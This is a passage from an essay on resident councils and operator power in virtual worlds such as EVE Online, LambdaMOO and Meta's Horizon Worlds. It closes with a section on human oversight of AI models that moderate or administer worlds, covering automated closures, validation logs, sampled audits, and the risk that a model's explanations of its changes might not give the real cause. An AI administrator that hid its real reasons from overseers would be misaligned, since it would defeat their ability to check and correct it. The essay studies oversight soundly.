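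In December 2016 a new company, Standing Stone Games, took over both games. Sev (2016) wrote in *Standing Stone Games FAQ* that the company was made up of the same groups that had worked on the games for years. It is unclear whether The Lord of the Rings Online's council lasted until then, or whether it led to any change in the game. The council's secrecy would have hidden successes as well as failures, because a member who talked Turbine out of a bad idea could not say so.

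### Meta's forum on bullying

Meta's project concerned Horizon Worlds, a virtual world in which residents build smaller worlds for others to visit. The company was preparing to let them create members-only worlds. Meta (2023) described a test version in which each of these worlds could have up to 150 members, with up to 25 present at once. Meta wanted creators to set and enforce their own rules there, which raised the question of what the company should do when people bullied each other in a private space.

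Harris (2022), in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, announced that participants would make "non-binding recommendations" and that Meta would then publish the results with a response and an explanation of any planned actions.

The forum used deliberative polling, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford, developed in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. An ordinary survey records what people say about a subject they may never have considered. A deliberative poll asks a sample the same questions before and after its members have studied the subject and argued about it. Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab, which directed the design, described the steps:

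1. Fourteen survey firms recruited more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, speaking 23 languages. Weighted, the sample stood for the world's social media users outside China.
2. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires but did not deliberate. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study that used data from this and two other polls, states that assignment to the two groups was random.
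3. Participants received briefing materials on 56 proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
4. Over a weekend in December 2022, they met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue to speak, prompted quiet people and stepped in when someone was uncivil.
5. Each group wrote questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
6. Everyone answered the questionnaire again.

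The main results for members-only spaces were as follows. Apart from the first, the proposals applied to spaces with repeated bullying or harassment.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video from members-only spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Take action against the creators | 57% | 67% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Require creators to take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
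| Notify people when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Stop creators making money from the space | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Support rose for every proposal, by 9 to 12 points for the first five but only 4 to 7 for the harsher penalties. Participants apparently distinguished between the measures rather than simply becoming angrier about bullying. Stanford concluded that they had declined to endorse severe punishments, although 54 per cent wanted to stop creators making money.

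Individual opinions shifted less than the percentages suggest. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the average rating for access to video rose only from 6.8 to 7.3. Many people near the middle of the scale probably moved slightly in favour.

Stanford's announcement of the results gives no figures for the control group, so it does not show how much of each change came from the forum. If a news story about harassment had appeared that week, support would also have risen among people who never joined a discussion. If it had risen by 5 points in the control group, deliberation would explain only 7 of the 12 points on video.

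A control group also can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. Spending two days on the harm done by harassment might make anyone more willing to act against it, whatever arguments they heard. However, participants' scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points, and more than 80 per cent thought the experts had presented different views in a balanced way.

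### What Meta did with the results

Stanford published the forum's results in June 2023. The same day, Clegg (2023) wrote for Meta in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that the forum had given the company valuable insights and shown that the method could work globally. He mentioned no action that resulted from it, and most of his post announced another forum on a different subject.

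Meta has since credited the forum with a "direct role" in one change, a feature called mute assist, which detects speech and can automatically mute strangers who swear, depending on the level each person chooses. Meta began testing it in a few worlds in October 2023, according to Lokmat Times' *Meta's Horizon Worlds new feature lets you 'mute' people with foul language* (2023). Meta later extended it to public worlds and turned it on by default in those rated for ages 10 and up or 13 and up, though creators can turn it off.

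Meta's claim is plausible because the forum also covered public spaces. But the company had chosen to focus on closed spaces, and mute assist only changes what one person hears in a public space. It doesn't address creators who tolerate bullying.

Some of Meta's penalties for members-only worlds resemble the proposals in the poll. Under Meta's *Manage reports for members-only worlds in Worlds*, creators get a warning if they leave a member's report unresolved for seven days. After fourteen days, Meta hides the world from search. If the report stays open, Meta can bar new members and eventually remove the world permanently.

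Hiding a troublesome world was supported by 63 per cent of participants, but removing one by only 43 per cent. Meta's rules, however, impose these penalties for neglect rather than repeated bullying, so a creator who closes every report on time apparently avoids them even if the bullying continues.

Meta doesn't attribute the rules to the forum. UploadVR's *Meta Tests Members-Only Horizon Worlds For Clubs & Communities* dates the first test of members-only worlds to January 2023, a month after the deliberations. When Meta added the reporting tool that May, it cited user feedback, outside experts and lessons from the test. The forum's answers may have influenced the staff who wrote the rules, since Meta could have seen them by then, but the company didn't say so when it had an obvious opportunity.

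### Who resembles the residents, and who can come back?

A random sample is much harder for a bloc to capture than an election. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary island world, has 10,000 residents, 500 of whom belong to a sailing club. If every club member votes in an election but only a tenth of the others do, the club casts 500 of 1,450 votes, or 34 per cent. If the operator instead draws 200 names at random, the sample will include 10 club members on average, and usually between 4 and 16.

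Random selection reliably produces a representative group only when the group is large. If a club makes up 5 per cent of players and the operator draws ten names, there is about a 60 per cent chance that no club member will be chosen, and a single member would give the club twice its proportional share. Ten people can meet with developers and argue about a design, while a group of 200 can resemble the population but has to be split up and surveyed.

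The operator also decides which population to sample. Meta chose the world's social media users, many of whom had probably never entered Horizon Worlds. This is defensible, because people who stay away for fear of harassment also have an interest in the rules, and a sample of current residents would leave them out. But Meta consulted people who would not have to live with the results, and gave members of the affected communities no special say. In a game like EVE Online, a lottery among residents would give people with several accounts several chances of being picked unless the company checked identities.

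Appointment is a better way to find expertise. Blizzard could look for someone who knew about accessibility, while a lottery might miss such people and an election might reward a better-known candidate. But appointed members owe their seats to the company they advise, so a member who wants another year, or a first look at the next expansion, has a reason to be agreeable. The company has some reason to want honest critics, since it can't learn from flattery what players hate, but it does not need critics who can embarrass it. An appointed panel would also have been less useful to CCP in 2011, when players believed Gianturco's delegates about the company's plans partly because they had elected them.

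People chosen by lot don't face that pressure because they have no seat to keep, but this also means they can't follow up. At the end of the weekend, 79 per cent of Meta's participants were confident that the company would take the results seriously, but none of them then had the job of checking whether it did. EVE's delegates could go back to CCP about lag and unfinished features after the company refused them in June 2010. Meta's three later forums had new participants, dealt with AI products instead, and shrank from 1,545 people in 2023 to 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025.

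Meanwhile, Meta was changing Horizon Worlds, which the first group had discussed. In March 2026 it decided to drop Horizon Worlds from its VR headsets, then partly reversed the decision within days (Luna, 2026, *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*). By that autumn it planned to move most of Horizon Worlds into a mobile app for making and playing games. Participants had recommended rules partly because harassment may feel worse in virtual reality, and nobody was left to judge whether their advice still applied on a phone.

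Meta could have reduced this problem cheaply by inviting a few hundred of the same people back a year later, showing them what it had done, and polling them on whether it was enough. They still could not have made the company do more, but it would have had to answer people who remembered what they had asked for.

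## Were these bodies a check on operators or a form of public relations?

A council is a check on its operator if the operator acts differently because of it, and public relations if it changes only what people think of the operator. Meta praised its forum without naming anything that had changed because of it, which gave sceptics a familiar reason to think that operators consult residents mainly to look good.

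At the first EVE Online election, people were already arguing over whether the player council was a check on the operator, CCP, or a form of public relations, and Guadamuz (2008) titled his work *Democratic engagment or PR ruse?*. Computerwoche, writing after two elections, called the council "no gimmick" because CCP flew the members to Iceland and changed the game after hearing them. In the article quoted by Game Developer, Gianturco acknowledged that some people had at first dismissed the council as a "PR stunt".

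The same body can be both a check on operators and a form of public relations. At the 2011 emergency summit, the delegates pressed CCP to change and also vouched for it to angry players. The council was useful publicity in quieter times too. In *GDC Austin*, Nutt (2009) reported on a talk in which CCP's Óskarsson explained to other developers why the council worked and also forecast 340,000 subscribers by year's end.

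### Gods and governments

Richard Bartle, who co-created MUD1, the first virtual world, thinks that people who ask for player democracy misunderstand what an operator is. He wrote *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (2006) in response to scholars who accused developers of ruling like dictators. Burke's *Play of State* (2004), for example, treats the developer as a state because the developer sets and changes the laws of its world. In *Papers Uploaded* (2012), Bartle called his paper a rejoinder to people who think virtual worlds should be democracies.

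Bartle's argument starts with theft. A government can forbid stealing and punish thieves, but it has to catch them first, because it cannot change the laws of physics. A developer can rewrite the world so that nobody can pick up another player's property. Bartle concluded that this makes the developer a god rather than a government, so players cannot depose it and it cannot give up its powers.

Each time a measure passed on LambdaMOO, a wizard still had to choose whether to write the code, and no promise could remove that choice. Bartle therefore called the residents' power illusory. He thought A Tale in the Desert was more candid because its developer openly kept a veto, but he added that "a deity with a parliament is still a deity". When CCP presented its elected council in 2007, it invited Bartle to speak, and he warned that players would have power only while they did what the company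 wanted.

Bartle also argued that designers ought to keep control. He compared a world's physics to the composition of a painting. Painters could work around a government order to include a lamb in every picture, but if the government dictated the composition, there would be no art left. He considered a world run as a co-operative, whose players would elect its developers and bind them with real contracts. He thought this might work in a social world, but he doubted that most players could design well. He also feared that organised troublemakers would take over and change the physics to drive out their opponents, since "physics is instant, but the law takes time".

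The record supports Bartle on what operators are able to do. LambdaMOO's wizards took their power back with one post, and Jagex lowered its pass mark after voters had refused. But he draws too sharp a contrast between operators and governments. A government that commands an army could ignore its courts, but it usually obeys them because it would lose too much by defying them. An operator's promise can hold for the same reason, so its strength depends on how much the operator would lose by breaking it. Decentraland's founders also did something that Bartle thought gods could not do when they threw away the key to the currency's contract, though they gave up control of only one part of their world.

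Bartle's argument about art applies to votes on design, such as whether to add a skill to RuneScape. It has little bearing on LambdaMOO's arbitration or the laws of a Second Life town, which concern how people treat one another. He did not object to players governing themselves in this way, and he described tools that help them form guilds and enforce group decisions as standard in new worlds.

### What administrators owe

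Raph Koster, the designer of Ultima Online and Star Wars Galaxies, accepted that whoever controls the machine has the last word, but thought this power created duties. *Declaring the Rights of Players* (Koster, 2000) drafts a declaration modelled on the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and the American Bill of Rights. Its third article gives the community a right to know the standards by which the person in control uses his power. The sixth lets members help shape the code of conduct, directly or through representatives, though the administrator can overrule them. The fourteenth entitles them to an account of what administrators have done.

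These articles claim a right to be informed, to raise issues, and to be punished fairly under published rules, but no power to make or block decisions. One administrator who read the draft summed up the sixth article as "So admins have to listen, not act."

Koster makes his moral case by comparing an operator to the owner of an empty lot who invites the public to camp there. If some of the campers die in a mineshaft that he left uncovered, the owner ought to feel responsible. Koster argues that an operator who invites people to settle in a world takes on a similar duty, and the declaration states that residents keep their rights even though they can always leave. Other administrators asked why a creator should be bound by an emotional investment that other people had chosen to make. A colleague pointed out that the servers were somebody's private property.

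Koster then rewrote the declaration in plain English and presented it as advice to administrators. The content hardly changed, but administrators liked it much better, and some said they would sign it because it would make them look good. This strongly supports the cynical view of councils, since these administrators would accept the duties as long as nobody could enforce them. But Koster was paraphrasing an informal discussion, and many of the objections in it were hypothetical. He also called the exercise itself hypothetical, and expected few administrators to write the articles into a contract.

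Two operators said they would try to give users formal protections. Koster (2007), in *GoPets and avatar rights*, reported that Erik Bethke was offering $5,000 for help drafting a legal document for his online service, GoPets, that would include player-run tribunals and compensation for outages. Metaplace, a service for making virtual worlds that Koster was working on, announced terms modelled on an essay by Koster. His *Declaring the Rights of Metaplace Users* listed privacy, due process and ownership of intellectual property among the users' rights, but no vote. It is unclear how either plan worked in practice.

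The missing vote was consistent with Koster's views. In *Virtual Citizenship Association*, he criticised a group for wanting participatory democracy in online worlds, since some worlds might not be suited to it. He preferred a contract about how operators must treat players. In a comment on that post, Bartle asked why campaigners for players' rights never targeted the people who run guilds. The question was fair, because an alliance leader in EVE Online who gives members a list of candidates also has power over them.

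Bartle and Koster therefore disagree less about democracy than about what operators owe residents. Bartle called residents' right to leave "the only hard reason why developers need ever listen" and left everything else to developers' feelings and ethics. Koster wanted those ethics written down, so that residents could at least point to the article an operator had broken.

### Voice that persuades and voice that binds

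The economist Albert Hirschman studied the same problem in firms, clubs and states in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) built on. Dissatisfied people can leave (exit) or complain to whoever is in charge (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain. Hirschman thought that members grow loyal to an organisation in which they have considerable power, or think they do.

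The best theoretical support for calling councils public relations is the idea that residents stay if they have influence "or think they have" it. If so, an operator gains from a council that only looks powerful. Residents may stop believing, though. Facebook let its users vote formally, but the votes never bound the company, and by the end fewer than one in a thousand users took part.

Frey and Schneider distinguish two kinds of voice. Affective voice expresses feelings and tries to persuade, as a protest or forum post does. Effective voice produces a binding result through a transparent procedure. EVE's elections combine the two, because players' votes decide who sits on the council but the council can only persuade CCP. Jagex's polls give players effective voice over most new content, and LambdaMOO's ballots also gave players effective voice until May 1996.

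Neither kind is always better in their account. They cite a revolt on the discussion site Reddit, where volunteer moderators forced out the chief executive without any formal power to do so. They also warn that binding procedures attract people who want to sabotage them, as Tchinek did when he opened a case against every arbitrator on LambdaMOO.

One proposal is a threshold above which a petition obliges those in charge to respond. In Madrid, the city council must consider any proposal on its online platform that 1 per cent of the population supports. CCP's original 5 per cent rule looked similar, but it bound only the delegates.

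The distinction doesn't account for how long a company will honor a binding result. Jagex's promise to let players vote on changes to the polls gave them effective voice until the company stopped keeping it. But Frey and Schneider help explain why exit works better in some places than others. Someone who cancels an EVE subscription stops paying CCP, whereas someone who leaves a Facebook group in disgust may still be on Facebook, where the company can use the departure to improve its profile of them for advertisers.

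The legal and media scholars de Zwart and Humphreys (2014), in *The Lawless Frontier of Deep Space*, called the democracy of EVE's council "simply an illusion" because it was a consultative committee whose requests CCP could ignore. But they thought the council had power through publicity and its ability to mobilise players. In their view, CCP had formalised many developers' practice of privately asking influential guilds for advice, and had added an election. They also observed that delegates work willingly but unpaid, and that the confidentiality agreement lets information flow up to CCP, which controls what comes back.

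If players help make the game, consulting them is more than customer service. In *Beyond Management*, Taylor (2006) described players as "central productive agents" in game culture and drew on participatory design, the practice of involving users in design work. By that standard, a council could do its job without governing anyone, as long as its members' work shaped the game.

### Fourteen bodies and six powers

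The table scores each body's power over its operator when that power was greatest. LambdaMOO has two rows because its wizards changed the rules. The operator of the Confederation of Democratic Simulators is Linden Lab. "Partly" means a power had a large exception, and the last column explains scores that readers could reasonably dispute.

| Body | Told | Raise | Decide | Block | Judge | Survive | Reasons for contested scores |
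|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat's sheriff and polls | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Raise: the operators chose the questions. Decide: accounts conflict on whether a poll led to limits on weapons. |
| MediaMOO's council | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Decide: it tightened admissions, but Bruckman could refuse. Judge: she reversed its exclusion of SamIAm. |
| LambdaMOO's ballots and arbitration, to May 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Decide: wizards vetted petitions first. Block: wizards promised to make no social decisions but made some. |
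| LambdaMOO's ballots and arbitration, after May 1996 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Told: wizards no longer had to justify every social decision. Decide: they kept a veto, but promised to obey a vote to close. Judge: they could veto judgments. |
| CCP's appointed council of 2003 | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No | No | Told: it is unclear what developers shared. |
| EVE Online's elected council | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Block: CCP has dropped plans after objections, but no rule made it do so. Survive: CCP has held elections since 2008 by choice. |
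| Confederation of Democratic Simulators | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Decide: only on land it rents. Survive: it outlived the loss of its first site, but Linden Lab could close its regions. |
| Linden Lab's open meetings | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
| Old School RuneScape's polls | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Raise: Jagex writes the questions. Decide: it can cancel an update that passed. Block: it exempts some changes and can repeat a vote. |
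| Facebook's votes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No | Decide and block: results were binding only above a turnout that no vote came near. |
| A Tale in the Desert's petitions | Unclear | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | No | Decide: the developer could veto a law or never code it. Judge: it is unclear who punished offenders. |
| Decentraland's DAO | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Decide and block: a security board can cancel results. Judge: voters set moderation policy. Survive: nobody controls the currency's contract, but somebody must maintain the world. |
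| World of Warcraft's Community Council | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Told: members saw no unannounced plans. |
| Turbine's player councils | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Told: members could not pass on what they learned. |
| Meta's forum | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Told: Meta briefed participants for a single weekend. Raise: they voted on a set list of proposals. |

As Bartle would have predicted, none of these bodies could be sure of surviving if its operator wanted to abolish it. The two that came closest relied on something outside the operator's control. The confederation could rent land elsewhere when Linden Lab took back its first site, and Decentraland's founders had destroyed a key they could not recover.

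How long a body lasted does not show how powerful it was. LambdaMOO's residents had the widest powers and kept them for about three years. EVE's council cannot decide or block anything and has lasted since 2008, probably in part because CCP has little reason to abolish a body that cannot stop it. The confederation makes its own laws and has lasted even longer, but those laws cost Linden Lab nothing, and the citizens pay the company rent every month.

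### Why did operators give way?

Operators made their biggest retreats because their revenue was threatened. CCP returned its focus to spaceships in 2011 after losing about 8 per cent of its accounts, and Jagex dropped its ideas for more expensive membership in 2025 after protests and bad reviews. Facebook's users had no subscription to cancel, and the company overrode 88 per cent of the votes in its last ballot.

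For EVE, this explanation depends on the order of events. CCP laid off staff and changed course months after the emergency summit, once the losses were clear. Because de Zwart and Humphreys mention the cancellations and layoffs before the summit, their account could suggest that CCP called in its delegates because it was already losing money.

LambdaMOO's wizards made the widest promise in the table because judging disputes had worn them out. They were volunteers with no subscribers, so revenue cannot explain the promise, and they gained little from settling other people's quarrels. The wish to avoid judging disputes also fits Linden Lab, which left residents and landlords to settle those that its terms of service did not cover.

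If operators share power to reduce the work of judging disputes, we would expect them to take it back once the new system makes more work than it saves. LambdaMOO's wizards did this in 1996, when they complained of constant harassment. Residents may not want the work either. Koster's *Why Online Games Are Dictatorships according to Cory Doctorow* summarises Doctorow's argument that democracy can be fun but governing is not. That may be why most of the people Robin Linden asked in 2004 wanted no government in Second Life.

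Operators needed residents' knowledge, which explains quieter successes, such as EVE's skill queue, and why developers often tried out ideas on delegates. That knowledge was not enough to change the outcome when CCP was committed to a plan, as it was with Incarna.

Public embarrassment explains why operators create councils better than it explains why they obey them. CCP revived its council after the 2007 scandal, and Blizzard announced its own while its parent company was under investigation. Players' anger over the published June 2010 minutes probably did help change CCP's plans, but Facebook stopped holding votes even though critics had called one of them a farce.

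An operator can also punish a council member who embarrasses it. In 2012 Gianturco mocked a distressed player on a live stream and gave the audience the player's name. De Zwart and Humphreys report that CCP banned Gianturco from the game for thirty days, though he had apologised and offered to resign from the council. They suggest that the company might have dismissed the same remark from a less prominent player as a bad joke.

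Jagex's polls and Decentraland's DAO fit none of these explanations neatly, because both operators limited their own power before any crisis with their residents. Jagex was reviving an old game for people who disliked what the company had done to it since, and Decentraland was selling tokens to people who would not want its developers to change the rules later. In both cases the promised limits were probably part of what customers were paying for. These operators were also concerned about revenue, but from customers they hoped to win.

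### How could anyone tell what a council adds?

Councils tend to succeed when residents are angry, which makes it hard to know whether the delegates or the anger moved the operator. Three episodes, all on matters the operator cared about, help separate the two. The fifth council objected to Incarna before the mass protests, but CCP went ahead. The following summer, players and delegates objected together, and CCP eventually changed course. RuneScape's players protested about prices in 2025 without an elected council, and Jagex gave way. In these cases, operators gave way only when players protested, whether or not a council was involved. Three episodes at two companies are too few to establish a general rule.

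To judge a council's influence, one would need to compare how often the operator carried out its requests with how often it carried out similar requests the council had not raised. CCP implemented 20 of the 128 topics that delegates raised in the first year or so, but it doesn't seem to have published a rate for other requests. If that rate was 15 per cent, CCP would have made about 19 of the 20 changes anyway, whereas at 5 per cent it would have made about 6, and the council could take credit for the other 14.

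CCP could use a lottery to test whether discussing requests with delegates affects what gets into the game. The delegates would choose forty requests of similar popularity and difficulty, and the company would pick twenty at random to discuss with them, leaving the rest to its normal planning. After two years, anyone could count how many from each group were in the game. Because the requests were assigned at random, a large difference would be good evidence that the discussions mattered. Delegates might resent having to keep quiet about half of their list, and the test could not measure their influence during a player revolt, since no company would provoke one for research.

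A simpler method would be for CCP to record each task's priority before and after delegates commented on it, then publish the record once the feature was released. It would also help to compare the objections delegates made in private with those they took to the press. If CCP changed its mind only after public objections, the council's main contribution would be publicity.

### What the evidence leaves out

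The table covers fourteen bodies that differ in almost everything, including size, decade and business. EVE Online has paying subscribers, disciplined alliances, an interested press and an elected council, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. De Zwart and Humphreys warned that it may be extremely difficult to apply the lessons of EVE's council to other platforms, because in-game alliances and corporations support its elections.

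Most accounts also come from people who had something at stake. Bruckman created the council whose failure she described, Gianturco chaired the one he praised, and Stivale had friends in the disputes he recorded. Bartle and Koster, who wrote about whether anyone should limit designers, were designers themselves. Their testimony is most reliable when it goes against their interests or when opponents agree. For example, LambdaMOO's wizards admitted making the social decisions their critics accused them of.

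The evidence mostly leaves out worlds that closed, because their forums, ballots and chat logs often disappear with the servers. Bartle called the histories and memories that remain "mere echoes of what once was". This gap could mislead in either direction. Some operators may have had to close because they ignored their residents and too many left, and those cases would be the strongest evidence that leaving was a check on operators. Other closed worlds may have had councils that achieved nothing, and leaving them out would make councils look more effective than they usually were.

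Quarrels also leave more evidence than routine work does. A council that quietly improved a game would attract little attention, and so would one that its operator stopped inviting to meetings. Even for World of Warcraft, a major game from a large company, it is unclear whether the council still meets.

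## What does the record suggest for people who oversee a world run by an AI model?

As of December 2026, no virtual world that people use seems to have an AI model doing all of the administrators' work. Models do parts of it, judging players' actions in games, closing rule-breaking sessions and answering newcomers' questions. Most of these are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots.

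In this section, a "model-run world" is one where an AI model enforces the rules, changes the world or settles disputes. An "overseer" is a person with some authority to watch, question, correct or stop that model. The lessons below are inferences, because they come from worlds that people ran and nobody has tested them on a model-run world.

### Where models already do an administrator's work

In a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a game master describes the world, decides what follows from the players' actions and enforces the rules. Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, presented a model that does this job for one player. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) automated it for groups. In its system, one model tells the story as game master. A second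 model, the judge, checks every action before it reaches the game master and sends back any that break the rules or don't fit the story, with a reason.

Nine experienced players tested the system, and the judge rejected something from each of them. Six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate, but six also found the checks easy to get around. Five said the game master tended to misunderstand what they were trying to do. The models were small and no longer new, so larger, newer ones might do better. A player could only reword a rejected action or stop playing, but a bad ruling wasted an evening at most.

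Running a persistent world is harder because consequences have to last. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a story told in instalments. Each model had to update a world's central record to match the story by sending requests to an engine, the only program that could write to the record. In one example, a courier carries a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. A model that just sets the gate to "open" records the gate correctly but leaves out the handover, so the record will be wrong about who has the card.

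The best of the eight models completed 81 per cent of the required events and got right 74 per cent of the relations between them, such as cause and order. The others completed 69 to 75 per cent of the events and got 51 to 63 per cent of the relations right. The models did worst on causal checks, averaging 68 per cent when the world came ready-made and 36 per cent when they started with only a map. No people took part, and another language model judged some of the results. Several of the eight were small versions, so the strongest models may do better.

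Models have more authority over people when they moderate. Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, has software that monitors games as they run and can shut down a single server, which is one running copy of a game. VOI's *Strengthen Content Moderation System with AI, Roblox Closes 5,000 Problematic Servers* reports that the software was closing about 5,000 servers a day in March 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?*, the company first ran the software in "shadow mode", in which it flagged servers without closing them and people checked its choices.

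Roblox (2025) stated that it uses AI only where it clearly beats people working at scale in both precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that are flagged). It keeps people for rare cases, complex investigations and appeals. According to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*, the company estimated that checking all its chat and voice would take hundreds of thousands of human reviewers working continuously.

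Roblox users can appeal a decision, but Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation* notes that an appeal may not apply to a penalty that has already ended, such as a 20-minute timeout. An appeal also can't bring back a game that was interrupted when its server was closed. Some decisions involve no human judgment until a user complains. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry in a public database, records that Roblox acted against extremist content on 9 July 2026, the day someone posted it, and describes the decision as "Fully automated". On Meta's social networks, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. In all these cases, the operator's staff can overrule the software, but no body of residents can.

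Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, is the closest thing to a model-run community. Its posting members are AI agents, programs that act on their owners' behalf. Fortune (2026) reported that its founder, Matt Schlicht, watched his agent build the site. The Week's *Moltbook* cites an NBC News report that he had "largely handed the reins" to this agent, which reads new posts, makes announcements and welcomes members. People can tell their agents how to join but can't write posts themselves. Moltbook therefore has a model as administrator but no human residents for it to govern, and Schlicht could presumably take back control.

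### Google DeepMind and EVE Online

The AI research that came with Google's investment in EVE Online's operator does not put a model in charge of the game. Ashurst, a law firm that advised on the deal, lists Google as the investor and DeepMind as the research partner. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio* reports that DeepMind runs an offline copy of the game on a local server, and that the research does not affect Tranquility, the live server.

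In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) described DeepMind's plan to start research on the offline copy and then move to EVE Frontier, a separate game, to study how people and agents can share a persistent world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents to EVE Online itself only "when capabilities are mature". Moufarek and Bolton did not say who would judge that, and they did not mention the player council. The council could raise the question with Fenris but has no power to block the move.

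In EVE, the agents would mostly be players or characters rather than administrators. Scarr (2026) noted in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of "Living Games" to the Test* that SIMA 2, DeepMind's general game-playing agent, has a fairly short memory of its interactions because a longer one would slow its responses. An administrator with that limit would need written records to treat similar cases consistently if they arose a month apart.

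Rock Paper Shotgun reported in May 2026 that the presentation of the partnership at EVE's annual convention left the plans for the game vague but drew no significant backlash. Money may be a bigger obstacle than player opposition. The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026) reports that Fenris cut nine jobs in early November, all on EVE Frontier, and then 25 more across the company in Reykjavik. Together, the cuts equal about a fifth of the 165 people its Icelandic company employed at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether they will delay the DeepMind research.

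A less ambitious system, Aura Guidance, already runs on the live server. CCP released it in February 2026 to answer new players' questions. The company's software searched the game's help channel for questions that other players had answered well, and stored tens of thousands of them. Aura finds the stored questions closest to a new one and builds a reply from their answers. If nothing matches well, it sends the player to the help channel. Aura once invented a ship called the Albatross. Players can close or ignore it, and CCP said it would shut the system down if a randomised trial showed it did not help new players stay.

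### Technical changes that settle social questions

In 1996 LambdaMOO's wizards admitted that they had never managed to make only technical decisions. Their repair to the arbitration software during the Tchinek affair, for example, was also a social decision. Letting a model maintain the world alone while people decide social questions will probably fail too, because the wizards' technical decisions would have raised social questions whoever made them.

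Roblox's recent switch to closing single servers is an example of an engineering change that also affects whether people who did nothing wrong can keep playing. Under the company's earlier method, moderation could affect a whole game when only a small part of it broke the rules.

A model could make many more such changes than a wizard, and much faster, so residents would find it harder to notice the important ones. It might also be unable to predict who would be worse off. None of the models that Chen and colleagues tested could reliably predict the state of a world 48 time units ahead. But a model could easily attach an explanation to every change, whereas the wizards stopped promising to justify each social decision because the arguments had worn them out. The explanation might not give the real cause, so overseers would have to check it against the world's records.

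Sorting changes by their effect on people would probably work better than sorting them by whether they look technical. Suppose the model that runs Harrow, the imaginary island world, proposes moving the harbour wall because boats keep getting stuck, but the move would also leave the fishermen's jetty on dry land. A rule could require a two-day delay before any change that takes something away from identifiable residents, so that they could object. Urgent repairs would need an exemption, and somebody other than the model should decide what is urgent. Jagex wrote an exemption for the "integrity" of its game and kept the power to decide what the exemption covers.

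### Who turns a vote into code?

Residents' votes have often needed an administrator to carry them out. On LambdaMOO a wizard, or administrator, had to program every successful ballot, and in A Tale in the Desert lawmaking stalled when the developer became inactive. A capable model could program each result within minutes. Operators would then find it harder to blame delays on a lack of staff, and Jagex would have less need to use its right to cancel approved updates that run into development trouble.

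But the model would also decide what the voters had meant. A ballot for an escape-proof jail, for example, leaves open whether prisoners may have visitors. LambdaMOO's wizards filled such gaps too, but many residents could program and were ready to argue about the result. If only the model reads the code in a model-run world, nobody may notice how it has filled the gaps. The residents' main problem would then be checking how their laws had been implemented, whereas on LambdaMOO it was getting them implemented at all.

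One remedy would be to have people vote on examples as well as the text. The jail petition could list ten situations, such as a friend arriving to visit or the jailer disappearing for a month, and give the right outcome for each. A separate program would test the law on all ten before it took effect, and people would review any wrong results. Voters would still have to think of the right situations to list.

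Some researchers already separate the model from the record it changes. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a game world for a human player in which a model's changes must pass a validation step. The system rejects any change that nobody has explicitly permitted, applies each permitted change completely or not at all, and keeps a log. This design would stop a model from breaking the rules of its world, but it can't show whether a rule matches what the voters wanted.

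If a model did the programming, laws would also be easier to enact. LambdaMOO's residents passed 44 ballots in about three years, and a model might be able to program that many in an afternoon. Few people would read every proposal, since only about a fifth of eligible visitors voted on most LambdaMOO ballots. Whoever chose which proposals reached the voters would then have a good deal of power, as Jagex does by writing its own poll questions.

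### An administrator that doesn't get tired

LambdaMOO's wizards took their power back largely because they were exhausted. A model can answer thousands of angry messages without tiring, so residents of a model-run world should be less likely to lose their votes for that reason. But a company still pays for the computers and must obey the law. If it dislikes a vote, runs short of money or faces a lawsuit, it could replace the model or change its instructions, and residents could lose their votes that way.

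Operators such as Curtis and Linden Lab also let residents judge disputes because they didn't want the work. An operator with a cheap AI moderator that can work nonstop has much less reason to share that job. Roblox (2026) hopes that players will need to report problems less and less as its automated systems improve. This is a good aim for a platform with many children on it, but it also removes one of the few reasons operators have had to let residents judge anything. People who want a say in a model-run world should probably get a written guarantee early, because the operator may never need their help enough to offer them one.

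Overseers would get tired if they tried to check every decision. Spending one minute on each of Roblox's 5,000 daily closures would take 83 hours of work a day. Checking a random sample is more realistic. Suppose 2 per cent of the closures were mistakes, or 100 a day. A reviewer who checked 50 random closures a day would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake on any given day, and would almost certainly find several within a week. The reviewer would learn roughly how often the system makes mistakes, but most people affected by those mistakes would still have to complain for themselves.

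### What overseers can find out

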